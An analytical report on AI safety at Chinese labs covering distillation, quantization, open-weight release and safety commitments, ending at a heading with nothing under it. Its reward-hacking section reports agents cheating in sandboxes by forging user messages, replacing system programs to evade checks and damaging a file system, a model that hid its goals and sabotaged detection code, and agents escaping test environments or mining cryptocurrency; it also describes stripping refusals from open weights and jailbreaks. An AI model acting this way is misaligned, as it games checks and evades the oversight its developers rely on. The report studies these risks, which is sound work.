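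Filtering a teacher model's outputs for harmful content would not stop every harmful trait from reaching the student. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which traits survived when researchers paraphrased the data, and even when the data's content contradicted the trait. The student may also acquire a trait that differs from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for 30 colours with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and found strong transfer among similar colours. Sometimes the student's preference for another colour grew more than its preference for the teacher's colour. A lab that checks only for the teacher's known faults could miss a related fault in the student.

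The effect is less worrying when the teacher and student come from different developers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that it occurs mainly when both start from the same model, and is weaker when training changes all the student's weights instead of a small added set. The review *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports no transfer between different starting models. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects* cites newer work in which traits did transfer between different models when the prompts covered many subjects.

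A Chinese model trained on Claude's answers is therefore unlikely to pick up traits in this way, though broad prompts make it possible. The risk is greater when a lab distils its own models, as American labs also do, because teacher and student often share a starting point. The transferred traits can also be harmless or useful, so a cautious teacher model might pass on some of its caution.

### The accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax

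In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

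Anthropic said the companies had sought Claude's skills in reasoning, coding and using tools. DeepSeek allegedly prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade other answers for use in reinforcement learning. Anthropic also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

Anthropic attributed the campaigns to the companies with "high confidence." It cited internet addresses, technical data attached to the requests, similarities in the infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It said the data in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. But the post contains no logs or account records that an outsider could check. Anthropic also competes with these companies and supports export controls, and it argued that the campaigns made those controls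 more necessary.

None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. The Chinese government has called such claims from American companies "groundless," according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*.

In a further US accusation in July, Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. He alleged that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. Moonshot had not responded when NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* appeared. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence, while some credited K3's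 own technical innovations.

The Insider reported that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, analysed K3's answers and found that it identified itself as Claude in a significant share of them. This suggests that K3's training data included text written by Claude. But Claude's answers are widely available online, so the result does not show how Moonshot got the text. A pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV objected that Moonshot was already testing K3 internally in April or May, before Fable had been available long enough to distil. That timing would not rule out distillation from an earlier Claude model.

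Nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of K3's ability came from distillation, as Transformer acknowledged even while arguing for tougher chip controls. If each of Moonshot's 3.4 million alleged exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be 6.8 billion, about 0.04 percent of the 15.5 trillion tokens used to pre-train Kimi K2. Distillation could still have had a large effect, because a small set of well-chosen examples can change a model's behaviour much more than the same amount of ordinary text.

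A chip shortage makes distilling a competitor's model more attractive. The competitor's model generates the training data on someone else's chips, so the lab can pay for that data instead of using compute it can't get. But Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation still requires advanced chips. It also says that frontier labs routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Scarcity may help explain why a lab would distil a rival's model, but labs with plenty of chips also use distillation.

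The accusations only loosely fit the idea that scarce compute leads companies to distill. In its February post, Anthropic named DeepSeek and Moonshot but not Alibaba, which has more compute, as this idea would predict. But it also didn't name Z.ai, whose compute is tightly limited. A company missing from the list may still have distilled Claude.

Anthropic also claimed that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. The training steps make this plausible, but Anthropic reported no test of it in its post. It alleged there that DeepSeek used Claude to write "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid such questions. If that is true, DeepSeek deliberately collected examples of one kind of restricted answer. It could have collected refusals about weapons or hacking the same way, using its own models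 if Claude's terms forbade using Claude.

### Whether a student misses the skills its teacher withholds

Distillation could also make a student model less dangerous. The Decoder raised this possibility after American and British government testers found that Kimi K3 was much weaker at exploiting software flaws than its general abilities would suggest. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks. Training examples collected from Claude would therefore contain few such attacks, and a model trained on them could become a strong programmer without learning to build the most difficult exploits.

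The institutes' test method fits this explanation. They switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full capabilities, but Moonshot would have had access only to the public versions, with the safeguards on.

This remains a hypothesis, because it assumes that Moonshot distilled Claude on a large scale, which nobody has demonstrated publicly. There are other plausible explanations. K3 may have had less training on long, difficult tasks, or Moonshot may have put little effort into hacking skills. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did even worse than K3 on the same tests, though Anthropic's February accusation did not mention Z.ai. Moonshot's earlier models could also have learned about hacking from the cyber-related data that the company removed for K3.1 Pro.

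Researchers could test this hypothesis by training two copies of one model with the same teacher, leaving the teacher's cyber filters on for one copy and turning them off for the other. If the copy trained with the filters on did worse only on cyberattacks, the hypothesis would have much stronger support. A simpler test would be to check whether K3 also falls behind on similarly difficult tasks that Claude's classifiers do not block.

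Even if the hypothesis is correct and a distilled model lacks its teacher's most dangerous skills, this gives weak protection. A lab could teach the missing skills later through reinforcement learning on hacking tasks. The Decoder also reported that K3 helped with exploits and attacks without refusing. A distilled model can lack the teacher's refusals as well as those skills, and its safety then depends on how quickly it acquires the skills.

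### Lower precision and shorter training

Labs can save memory by storing a model's numbers less precisely. A weight stored in 16 bits takes 2 bytes, while one stored in 4 bits takes half a byte. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters in its main network, so its weights would take

552 billion × 2 bytes = 1,104 gigabytes at 16 bits

552 billion × 0.5 bytes = 276 gigabytes at 4 bits.

Rounding a model's weights lets it fit on about a quarter as many chips, but it also changes the output slightly, which could affect refusals in borderline cases. Suppose a model gives a 52 percent probability to a word that begins a refusal and 48 percent to one that begins a helpful answer. If it always picks the likelier word, moving three points from the first to the second turns the refusal into an answer. Rounding could just as easily create a refusal as remove one, and it would make no difference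 where a refusal is much more likely than an answer.

DeepSeek used 4-bit storage for V4.1-Flash's cache, the model's working record of the text it has already read. Together with other changes, this cut the main part of the cache to 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of what V4-Flash needs. DeepSeek also used the 4-bit cache during training so the model could adapt to the rounding, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports only a marginal loss of performance. The model's refusals could still have changed even if its average performance barely did. Testing for this by running CAISI's 930 hacking prompts with and without 4-bit storage would cost about $13 at the V4 Pro price.

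Memory is the main limit on Huawei's chip production, so Chinese labs have an unusually strong reason to use less of it. But a well-supplied lab would also have good reason to use less, because agents that work through long documents need a lot of memory at any company, and a smaller cache lets a provider serve more customers with the same chips.

DeepSeek also trained V4.1-Flash to use fewer words when reasoning. During reinforcement learning, it subtracted a penalty that grew with the number of reasoning tokens, up to a limit. The size of the penalty depended on an effort setting b:

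penalty per token ∝ exp(−b / τ),

where τ controls how quickly the penalty falls as the effort rises. The public service offers b = 50, 75 or 100. If τ were 25, a made-up value, the penalty per token would be about 7.4 times as large at the lowest setting as at the highest. A model that reasons less may be less likely to notice that a request is harmful. On the other hand, R1's wavering shows that longer reasoning can also lead towards harmful detail. Testers would have to try each setting to find out.

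Shortening the safety training saves very little compute. A lab that trained three times on 10,000 safety examples of 2,000 tokens each would process 60 million tokens, or 1/750,000 of the 45 trillion that DeepSeek used to pre-train V4.1-Flash. Reinforcement learning for safety takes more compute, because the model has to write several answers to each prompt and another system has to judge them. With 16 answers of 2,000 tokens to each of 10,000 prompts, the model would write 320 million tokens, still a tiny fraction of the pre-training total.

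A lab might cut safety training to release a model sooner, or because it has too few people to prepare the data. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* attributes essentially all its gains from post-training to better and more varied data and training environments, rather than to new algorithms. If the same is true of safety, a lab would gain more from improving its training examples than from training longer on poor ones.

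### Automated rewards and cheating agents

Reinforcement learning is cheaper when software can check whether the model succeeded. For a coding task, the software runs a set of tests and gives a reward if they pass, so nobody has to read the code. Developers can then train on huge numbers of tasks, but automated checking also encourages reward hacking, because an agent can earn the reward by finding the answer somewhere instead of working it out.

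More reinforcement learning can make the problem worse. According to a blog post by the software vendor Noqta, DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes about 0.6 percent of the time on the Reward Hacking Benchmark, released in May 2026, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a related model trained with much more reinforcement learning, did so 13.9 percent of the time.

The habit of cheating may spread beyond the tasks where an agent learned it. In an Anthropic experiment described in The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat and then trained it on real programming tasks. It learned to cheat, and also began to hide its goals and sabotage code meant to detect misbehaviour. Further training on human feedback made it behave well in conversation but not when programming. However, the researchers had deliberately made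 cheating easy to learn.

*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes how DeepSeek's own agents cheated in its sandboxes, the isolated computing environments where agents work during training and testing. Agents searched system logs for leftover answers, sent messages forged to look like user requests, and tried to replace a basic system program to avoid checks. Others looked for existing solutions through software download services. After DeepSeek restricted access to files, one agent tried to get around the restriction by swapping the contents of two files, which damaged the file system and forced it to shut down.

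DeepSeek starts by trying to keep answers out of the sandbox. The agents that build a task and the agents that attempt it use different accounts, and the system deletes leftover files before saving the task. Several other agents then try to solve it, and an inspection agent reviews their work for ways to cheat. If it finds any, a repair agent changes the task and the checks begin again.

Inside the sandbox, a Linux security tool called AppArmor blocks access to protected files and internal communication channels, even for an agent with full administrator rights. A separate filter allows network connections only to approved addresses and services, and the approved list can change between stages of the task. If an agent crashes its environment, DeepSeek counts the attempt as a failure and sends a "repercussion" signal to the training system.

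Huang and colleagues say that these access controls solve only part of the problem. They do not report how much cheating the controls prevent, because their performance tests cover only the system's speed and efficiency. The controls also limit what an agent can do without necessarily changing what it has learned to try, so an agent that failed to cheat in training might succeed on a customer's computer with weaker protection.

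Xiaomi also tried to change the habit. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), its report on a new model, describes agents that found published fixes for software bugs and copied them. Xiaomi turned such cases into training examples to discourage the behaviour. It also removed leaked solutions from the tasks, looked for new ways the agents might cheat and audited the agents throughout training.

In its experiment, Anthropic also found a remedy that requires a change to the training instructions and almost no extra compute. When the instructions explicitly allowed cheating, the model still cheated but became much less likely to lie or sabotage in other situations. Strict warnings against cheating made this wider misbehaviour worse.

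Agents that cheat are common at labs with and without a chip shortage. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave frontier coding models new problems in an environment where the answers could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to find them, mostly on the hardest problems. Some searched the project's history for the fix, then the rest of the file system. Gui attributes this to earlier training in environments where such searches worked. Transformer reported that the UK AI Security Institute saw every frontier model it examined try to cheat on cyber tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

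Chinese companies with more compute have had trouble with agents too. Researchers developing ROME, an agent linked to Alibaba, said it connected to an outside machine without being told to and used computing resources to mine cryptocurrency, according to The Straits Times' *China’s AI agents can lie and scheme*. Security systems detected and stopped the activity.

DeepSeek's main defences also make little use of AI chips, which it is short of. One unit of its sandbox system runs about 3 million sandboxes a day on nearly 160 machines with ordinary processors. The file and network restrictions run on those machines, while the AI agents that inspect tasks need some time on AI chips. A chip shortage could limit how many tasks those agents inspect and how often, but it would not justify leaving the answers within reach of an agent attempting the task.

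## Why releasing the weights limits what a lab can protect

A developer's filters and account checks do not cover downloaded copies of a model, and neither do the restrictions DeepSeek places on its agents. The developer also cannot see what people ask those copies to do. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba all publish weights, so these limits apply to all four, however much they spend on safety.

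### What happens to safeguards after a download

Refusals trained into the weights come with the download, but users can remove them. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic's researchers altered a copy of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 so that it refused less and still did most normal tasks. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but its finding matches what users have done with other models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, count thousands of "uncensored" models on Hugging Face, including hundreds of versions of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. OpenAI has plenty of chips, so more compute does not solve the problem.

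A developer also cannot recall weights it has released. If someone finds a dangerous ability in a closed model, its provider can tighten the filters or withdraw the model, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a safer version and hope people switch. Cheung and Wang (2026) point out in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that once users have modified the files and passed them on, neither the developer nor a regulator can see where they went.

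Criminals can benefit from released weights. A ransomware analyst quoted in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) said that attackers who used to buy malicious chatbots or stolen account keys could now run GLM-5.2 themselves to write phishing emails and fraud scripts. Another expert in the article said much of the AI-written malware seen in real attacks was still poor.

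The largest models need expensive hardware, which gives some protection. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that most people lack the compute to run such models on a scale that would threaten China's national security. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) puts the minimum for that model at 217 gigabytes, which would mean compressing its 753 billion parameters to about 2.3 bits each. But an attack on a single target does not need a large deployment. In one Anthropic test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws into a working exploit after eight hours. The work cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices and needed 20 minutes of human attention.

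Companies that host an open-weight model for others can add their own filters. Interconnects reports that Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 requires a hosting company whose group revenue exceeds $10 billion over 12 months to pass Z.ai's security review before any commercial use. The clause does not cover smaller hosts, and criminals can ignore it.

### How a chip shortage encourages open release

A lab that cannot serve everyone who wants its model can publish the weights and let other companies run it on their own chips. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, a week after it stopped taking new subscriptions. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that open release lets a lab use computing capacity that others have paid for. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) reports that Moonshot and later Alibaba also sought a share of the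 revenue from outside companies that serve their models.

This means scarcity can weaken safety even if no lab cancels a test. A company without enough chips to run its model on its own servers, behind its own filters, has a reason to hand the model to hosts it does not supervise. The people Graylin met in Shanghai described a different problem, a lack of resources for testing and evaluation.

Z.ai's history suggests that the shortage is only part of the reason. Li Zixuan, a product director at the company, said its flagship model was closed in 2024, two years after the US chip controls began. DeepSeek's R1 then convinced Z.ai's leaders that a company could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money selling access to it. Li added that American customers would not trust a closed service from a Chinese company. The controls were in force before and after Z.ai changed its policy,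 so they cannot alone explain the change. They may have mattered more once the company had customers it could not serve.

Winning foreign users is itself a strong motive for releasing weights. Graylin and colleagues found that text services earn little inside China and that a growing share of the labs' revenue comes from abroad. Webster adds that DeepSeek's success showed startups how open release could attract investors and talent. Cheap models that customers can run themselves also put pressure on American companies' higher prices. Business Standard's *China's Z.ai to rival Anthropic, OpenAI in coding with new AI model* described Z.ai's licensing as a way to win as many users and developers as possible.

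The Chinese state encourages openness as well. Xi Jinping praised it at the Shanghai conference, and Cheung and Wang argue that it suits Beijing because ministries, banks and the military can run a downloaded model offline without a provider being able to cut them off, and because Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to a model whose weights are public. Lab leaders at the conference said they faced no government pressure to close their models, and Graylin concluded that commercial motives mattered more than political ones. Executives might not tell a foreign visitor about such pressure, but their account fits the companies' varied choices.

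Alibaba is the most useful comparison because it has its own cloud. Earlier in 2026 it offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its service. The lab leaders called Alibaba's closed models a business decision. Webster agrees, noting that a cloud company has more capacity to serve customers and other services to sell them. Chinese media reported a split inside Alibaba between technical staff, who wanted to publish all the weights, and managers, who cared more about revenue from paid access.

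ByteDance, which also has more chips than the startups, keeps its Doubao models closed, as we would expect if scarcity encouraged open release. However, Alibaba went back to publishing the weights of its top models with Qwen 3.8, and Meta helped popularise open-weight models in 2023 without facing US chip controls. Chan thinks limited compute makes open release more attractive but does not fully explain it.

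### Protections that can survive a download

A developer can remove dangerous material, such as detailed instructions for working with pathogens, from the training data. Removing the model's refusals does not then give it that knowledge, although someone who has the material could train the model on it or include it in a prompt.

Filtering the data takes little compute. If a classifier with 0.6 billion parameters read every token used to train Kimi K2, it would need

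(2 × 0.6 billion) / (6 × 32 billion) ≈ 0.6 percent

of the compute for the training run. A chip shortage is therefore a weak reason to skip it. Deciding what to remove takes experts, and checking the effect may require training a second model for comparison.

There is little evidence that filtering training data works on Chinese models. In the main example, Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the evidence that this worked comes from the company's own unverified test.

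GLM-5.3 also shows the limits of filtering only the data used in the first stage of training. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every improvement over GLM-5.2 to post-training, since the two share a base model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find security flaws. But its hacking skills grew faster than the company expected, especially in turning flaws into attacks. Filtering may work better for specific facts about biology than for a skill a model can build by practicing programming.

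Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a model hard to retrain for harmful purposes. Machine unlearning, a related method, is meant to erase selected knowledge from a model. Özcan and colleagues report that researchers have criticised both for damaging useful abilities or failing when people try to get around them, though they think it is too early to give up on either. Both methods need training compute, the resource DeepSeek finds hardest to get, so a shortage could slow this work more than it slows data filtering.

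### Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3

In a staged release, the developer gives a model to a few trusted users before publishing the weights. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold the weights back for about two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Selected security partners got access first. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August.

Z.ai gave the model's hacking ability as the reason for the delay. These are the company's own results:

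| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench: building exploits | 24.4% | 54.4% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym: tasks completed in six hours, out of 869 | 39 | 130 | 293 |

Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights, according to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. OpenAI had given that reason for delaying gpt-oss in July 2025. It trained a copy of the model to perform malicious tasks, and released the original after concluding that the altered copy was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. This kind of test suits open-weight models because it measures what a model can do after someone has tampered with it. Z.ai's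 model card gives hacking scores but no results from a test of this kind.

Most of the protections Z.ai described would not apply to copies of the model downloaded after the delay. The company said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Downloaded copies keep only the trained refusals, which Anthropic later found it could weaken. Z.ai also planned to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users, but it can enforce that restriction only on its own service. It acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the published weights.

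The delay also did not cover the whole model family. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash under the permissive MIT licence while still holding back the larger model. Anthropic used Flash to build the $20.40 exploit.

The two-week delay probably helped mainly by giving defenders time. Z.ai claims that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, including over 1,000 critical or high-severity ones, and it offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Every flaw that developers fixed before 28 August was one fewer for attackers to use. A longer delay would have given developers more time, but it would also have kept outside hosts from serving the model for longer, which matters because Z.ai is short of chips.

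### The Chinese debate and Beijing's draft export controls

Chinese officials and scholars have discussed the risks of open release for some time. A government-backed safety framework warned in 2025 that open models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, and proposed better assessment of how security flaws spread from one model to another. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) commentary welcomed the warning but found the proposed remedy unsatisfying.

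Some scholars want firmer limits. Huang Li has proposed a ban on publishing the weights of any model that could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. At a roundtable convened by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three levels of control. Developers would register basic technology, put frontier technology through a security assessment, and in principle keep the most sensitive technology closed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also recommends tiers, with open release allowed only on credible evidence that developers can reduce the risks.

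Beijing has since proposed export controls that could cover some open releases. On 16 October 2026 two ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The list was still a proposal on 20 November, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), although companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies.

The draft would ban exports of models trained on the country's most sensitive data, and of AI that meets set technical thresholds and generates malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a frontier model would need a licence if it was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten on measures such as performance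 or usage.

No Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the compute threshold, but Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max both exceed two trillion parameters. GLM-5.3 is well below that size, but its developer thought it risky enough to delay. It would need a licence only if it ranked in the top ten or fell under a separate rule on tools that find security flaws.

The draft may do little to stop open releases. It does not cover technology that is already public, and the government has promised simpler procedures, including automatic licences, for open-source exports, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Wagner and Lindblad (2026) headlined their analysis for Concordia AI "not the end of open weight." Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* leaves open whether the system will be extra paperwork or a new means of control.

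If Beijing refused licences, labs short of chips would suffer most. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that foreign customers could still use a Chinese model through its website, app or programming interface. The lab's filters would then cover those customers, but the lab would need enough chips to serve them. According to ChinaTalk, labs have an incentive to rush out large models before the rules become final. That could leave less time for testing.

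### The case for openness

Public weights let outsiders check a developer's claims without its permission. The researchers who found safety problems in DeepSeek's distilled models were also able to retrain the models and show that they could be made safer. With a closed model, outsiders have only the access the developer gives them.

Open models can also help defenders when closed models refuse their requests. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 because the guardrails on American models blocked its requests. Closed providers could partly solve this by approving trusted security teams in advance. But small teams and volunteer developers may not get approval, and a company investigating a breach may not want to send its records to an outside provider.

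Webster adds that a new release makes a difference only if an attacker already has the skill, computing resources and motive to use it, and lacked just a better model. Open release also adds less danger while the published models are much weaker than the best closed ones. This second argument has lost some force since the summer. In July, American and British testers found that Kimi K3 could not run code of its choosing, the most severe outcome, on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. Anthropic later reported that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on the same benchmark, compared with 56 for Anthropic's own restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview.

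## What the labs have promised and what they publish

Public weights let outsiders test a model, but it is harder for them to see what the developer did before releasing it. Most of the evidence for that comes from the developer's own promises and reports. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have all promised to test their models for safety and to be more open about their work. Yet DeepSeek released V3.2 and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with few or no published safety results.

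### Two sets of voluntary promises

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, a group of AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, was the only Chinese company among them. MiniMax and another Chinese startup, 01.AI, joined later.

China's AI Industry Alliance launched its AI Safety Commitments on 24 December 2024, and 17 Chinese companies endorsed them. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* names eight of the companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and MiniMax, but not Moonshot. The industry ministry's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), is a close partner of the Alliance.

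| | Seoul, May 2024 | Industry Alliance, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Assess risks before release; internal and external red-teaming | Rigorous safety and security tests, such as red-teaming |
| Safety staff | Assign responsibility and sufficient resources | Fund dedicated safety teams |
| Thresholds | Define the severe risks the company will not accept, and hold back a model it cannot keep below them | Not among the six pledges |
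| Disclosure | Publish a framework for severe risks and report on its use | More transparency and outside oversight |
| Deadline | Paris summit, February 2025 | 15 March 2025, for reports to CAICT |
| Who checks | Nobody with power to enforce | CAICT asks for reports but cannot enforce the pledges |

The Alliance's other pledges cover data security, the security of software and hardware, and research on frontier safety, particularly for AI agents and robots.

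The main difference is the threshold, which ties a test result to a decision. For example, a company might decide not to release a model that helps untrained people grow a dangerous virus. If a test shows that the model can do this, the company has to fix the model or hold it back. A company can keep the Alliance's promise to test by running the test, whatever the result.

Seoul's deadline was easy to check because companies had to publish their frameworks, and the Chinese signatories did not publish theirs. The Alliance's deadline is harder to check because a company could have answered CAICT's follow-up questions in full without the public learning anything about its tests. CAICT asked the companies how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for safety evaluations, to compile good practice for the industry. Concordia AI took this follow-up as a sign that CAICT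 was serious.

Even a pledge to fund a safety team is hard to verify from outside, because a department with "safety" in its name may mostly produce data, as TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) shows.

China has no single public body that checks whether companies keep these promises. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as the country's counterpart to the British and American institutes, does not test models itself. Singer and colleagues found that some of its members do, including CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory, but the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear. Then, in February 2026, CAICT added frontier risks to its safety benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

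Only some of the promised work needs many chips. Testing and research use compute, but a safety team's main expense is salaries, defining a threshold takes expert judgment, and transparency takes staff time to write reports. A lab that is short of chips could therefore keep several of its promises in full.

### The Shanghai framework

Chinese companies could build on the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. Under it, developers should identify severe risks, set thresholds, analyse the risks, compare them with the thresholds, reduce them, and assign responsibility for the whole process.

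The framework has two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning, such as a skill an attacker would need for a serious attack. A red line marks a risk the developer should not accept. If a model stays below the yellow lines, developers can release it normally but should keep monitoring it. If it crosses a yellow line, they should strengthen its safeguards and limit who can use it. If it crosses a red line, they should suspend development or release.

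*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) applies this approach to current models and also tests ways to reduce the risks. One method lowered a model's persuasion scores by up to 62 percent without weakening its general abilities. Safety reminders in the instructions gave only superficial protection against agents that cheat or reuse tools unsafely. A developer that adopted the framework could use some ready-made methods but would still need better protection against such agents.

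No commercial lab appears to have adopted the framework. If one did, its release reports should state which lines the model had crossed and give the test results that show this. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, first limiting access and strengthening safeguards, which resembled how the framework treats a model past a yellow line. But Z.ai's model card mentions neither the framework nor any threshold.

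Chinese labs have announced other safety measures since then. Wagner and Lindblad's October 2026 briefs covered Moonshot's curbs on hacking skills, ByteDance's new safety department and DeepSeek's work on reward hacking. Each measure deals with a particular model, team or problem. A framework would also show outsiders what the company would do if its next model turned out to be dangerous.

### DeepSeek: R1 and V3.2

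DeepSeek endorsed the Alliance's commitments less than a month before it released R1. Its safety report on the model came only in September 2025, when *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. The journal's referees had asked for more detail on several subjects, including safety.

DeepSeek tested R1 on six public safety benchmarks and on its own set of 1,120 questions about discrimination, crime, other harmful behaviour and ethics. It also tested the model in 50 languages and against a large collection of jailbreaks. The jailbreaks made R1 much less safe when it ran without DeepSeek's risk-control system.

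These tests show how R1 responds to harmful requests, but they do not measure how much its help would improve an attacker's chances. DeepSeek warned in the paper that better reasoning could make a jailbroken model's dangerous plans more practical. Measuring that risk would have required a different kind of test, such as a trial that compares people who have the model's help with people who don't.

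DeepSeek must have run some of the published tests after releasing R1, because it compared R1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released a month later, in February 2025. DeepSeek may have tested R1 itself earlier and added the comparison for the paper. Since the safety report does not separate tests run before the release from those run after it, it is good evidence that DeepSeek can run such tests but weaker evidence that they influenced the decision to release R1.

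DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of pre-deployment safety evaluations in the system card, the developer's published report on the model. The article said that skipping them would have been "extremely irresponsible", but acknowledged that DeepSeek might have tested the model without publishing the results. It also judged that V3.2 was probably too weak to be dangerous.

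A shortage of chips would be a poor excuse for this omission. DeepSeek already had the 1,120 questions from its work on R1. If V3.2 answered each in 2,000 tokens, the output would cost about $7.80 at the V4 Pro price used earlier. Grading would add a little more.

### Moonshot: K2 and K2.5

Moonshot published safety results for Kimi K2 in July 2025. It tested the model with Promptfoo, an open-source program that generates attacks automatically. The tests covered harmful content, help with crime, misinformation, privacy and security. Moonshot compared the results with those of DeepSeek and Qwen models, so it also used some compute to test those models.

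Six months later Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, and outside researchers who tested it reported that it had come out without a safety evaluation. Moonshot already knew how to run these tests and had an earlier report to use as a template. It may have skipped the tests to save time, or run them and not published the results.

### Z.ai: GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 in July 2026, it listed its findings alongside any results Z.ai had reported in each area. Z.ai had published results for coding, but CAISI recorded none from the company on cyber capabilities, resistance to agent hijacking, or safeguards.

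Z.ai published more about hacking with its next model, GLM-5.3, in August 2026. The model card lists 16 benchmarks, three of which measure hacking ability, and includes GLM-5.2's scores on those three. By then CAISI had already published its own hacking results for GLM-5.2. The card has no safety section and gives no results for refusals, jailbreaks, agent hijacking or biological misuse.

The hacking tests show that Z.ai had enough compute for a test of refusals. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 hacking tasks, the company gave GLM-5.3 up to six hours per task and assumed a speed of 115 tokens a second. The most it could have written is

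869 × 21,600 seconds × 115 tokens ≈ 2.2 billion tokens.

A refusal test with 930 answers of 2,000 tokens each would take 1.86 million tokens, less than a thousandth of that. Even if GLM-5.3 used only a tenth of its time on the hacking tasks, the refusal test would have needed less than a hundredth as many tokens. Z.ai either did not run such a test or left the results out of its card. The results would have been useful, because Anthropic, a competitor, later reported that simple attacks usually got past the model's safeguards (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026).

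Z.ai did name outside partners, including Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security firms such as Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). The article calls their work "red-teaming" but describes a search for flaws in other people's software. With the model's help, the partners found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects. That is evidence of what GLM-5.3 can do for a security team, but not of how it responds to a criminal.

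*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* also describes two weeks of safety evaluation with security partners before Z.ai released the weights. That work may have included attacks on the model's safeguards. The model card includes no findings from it, so outsiders cannot tell what the partners tested or whether Z.ai changed anything as a result.

### The releases side by side

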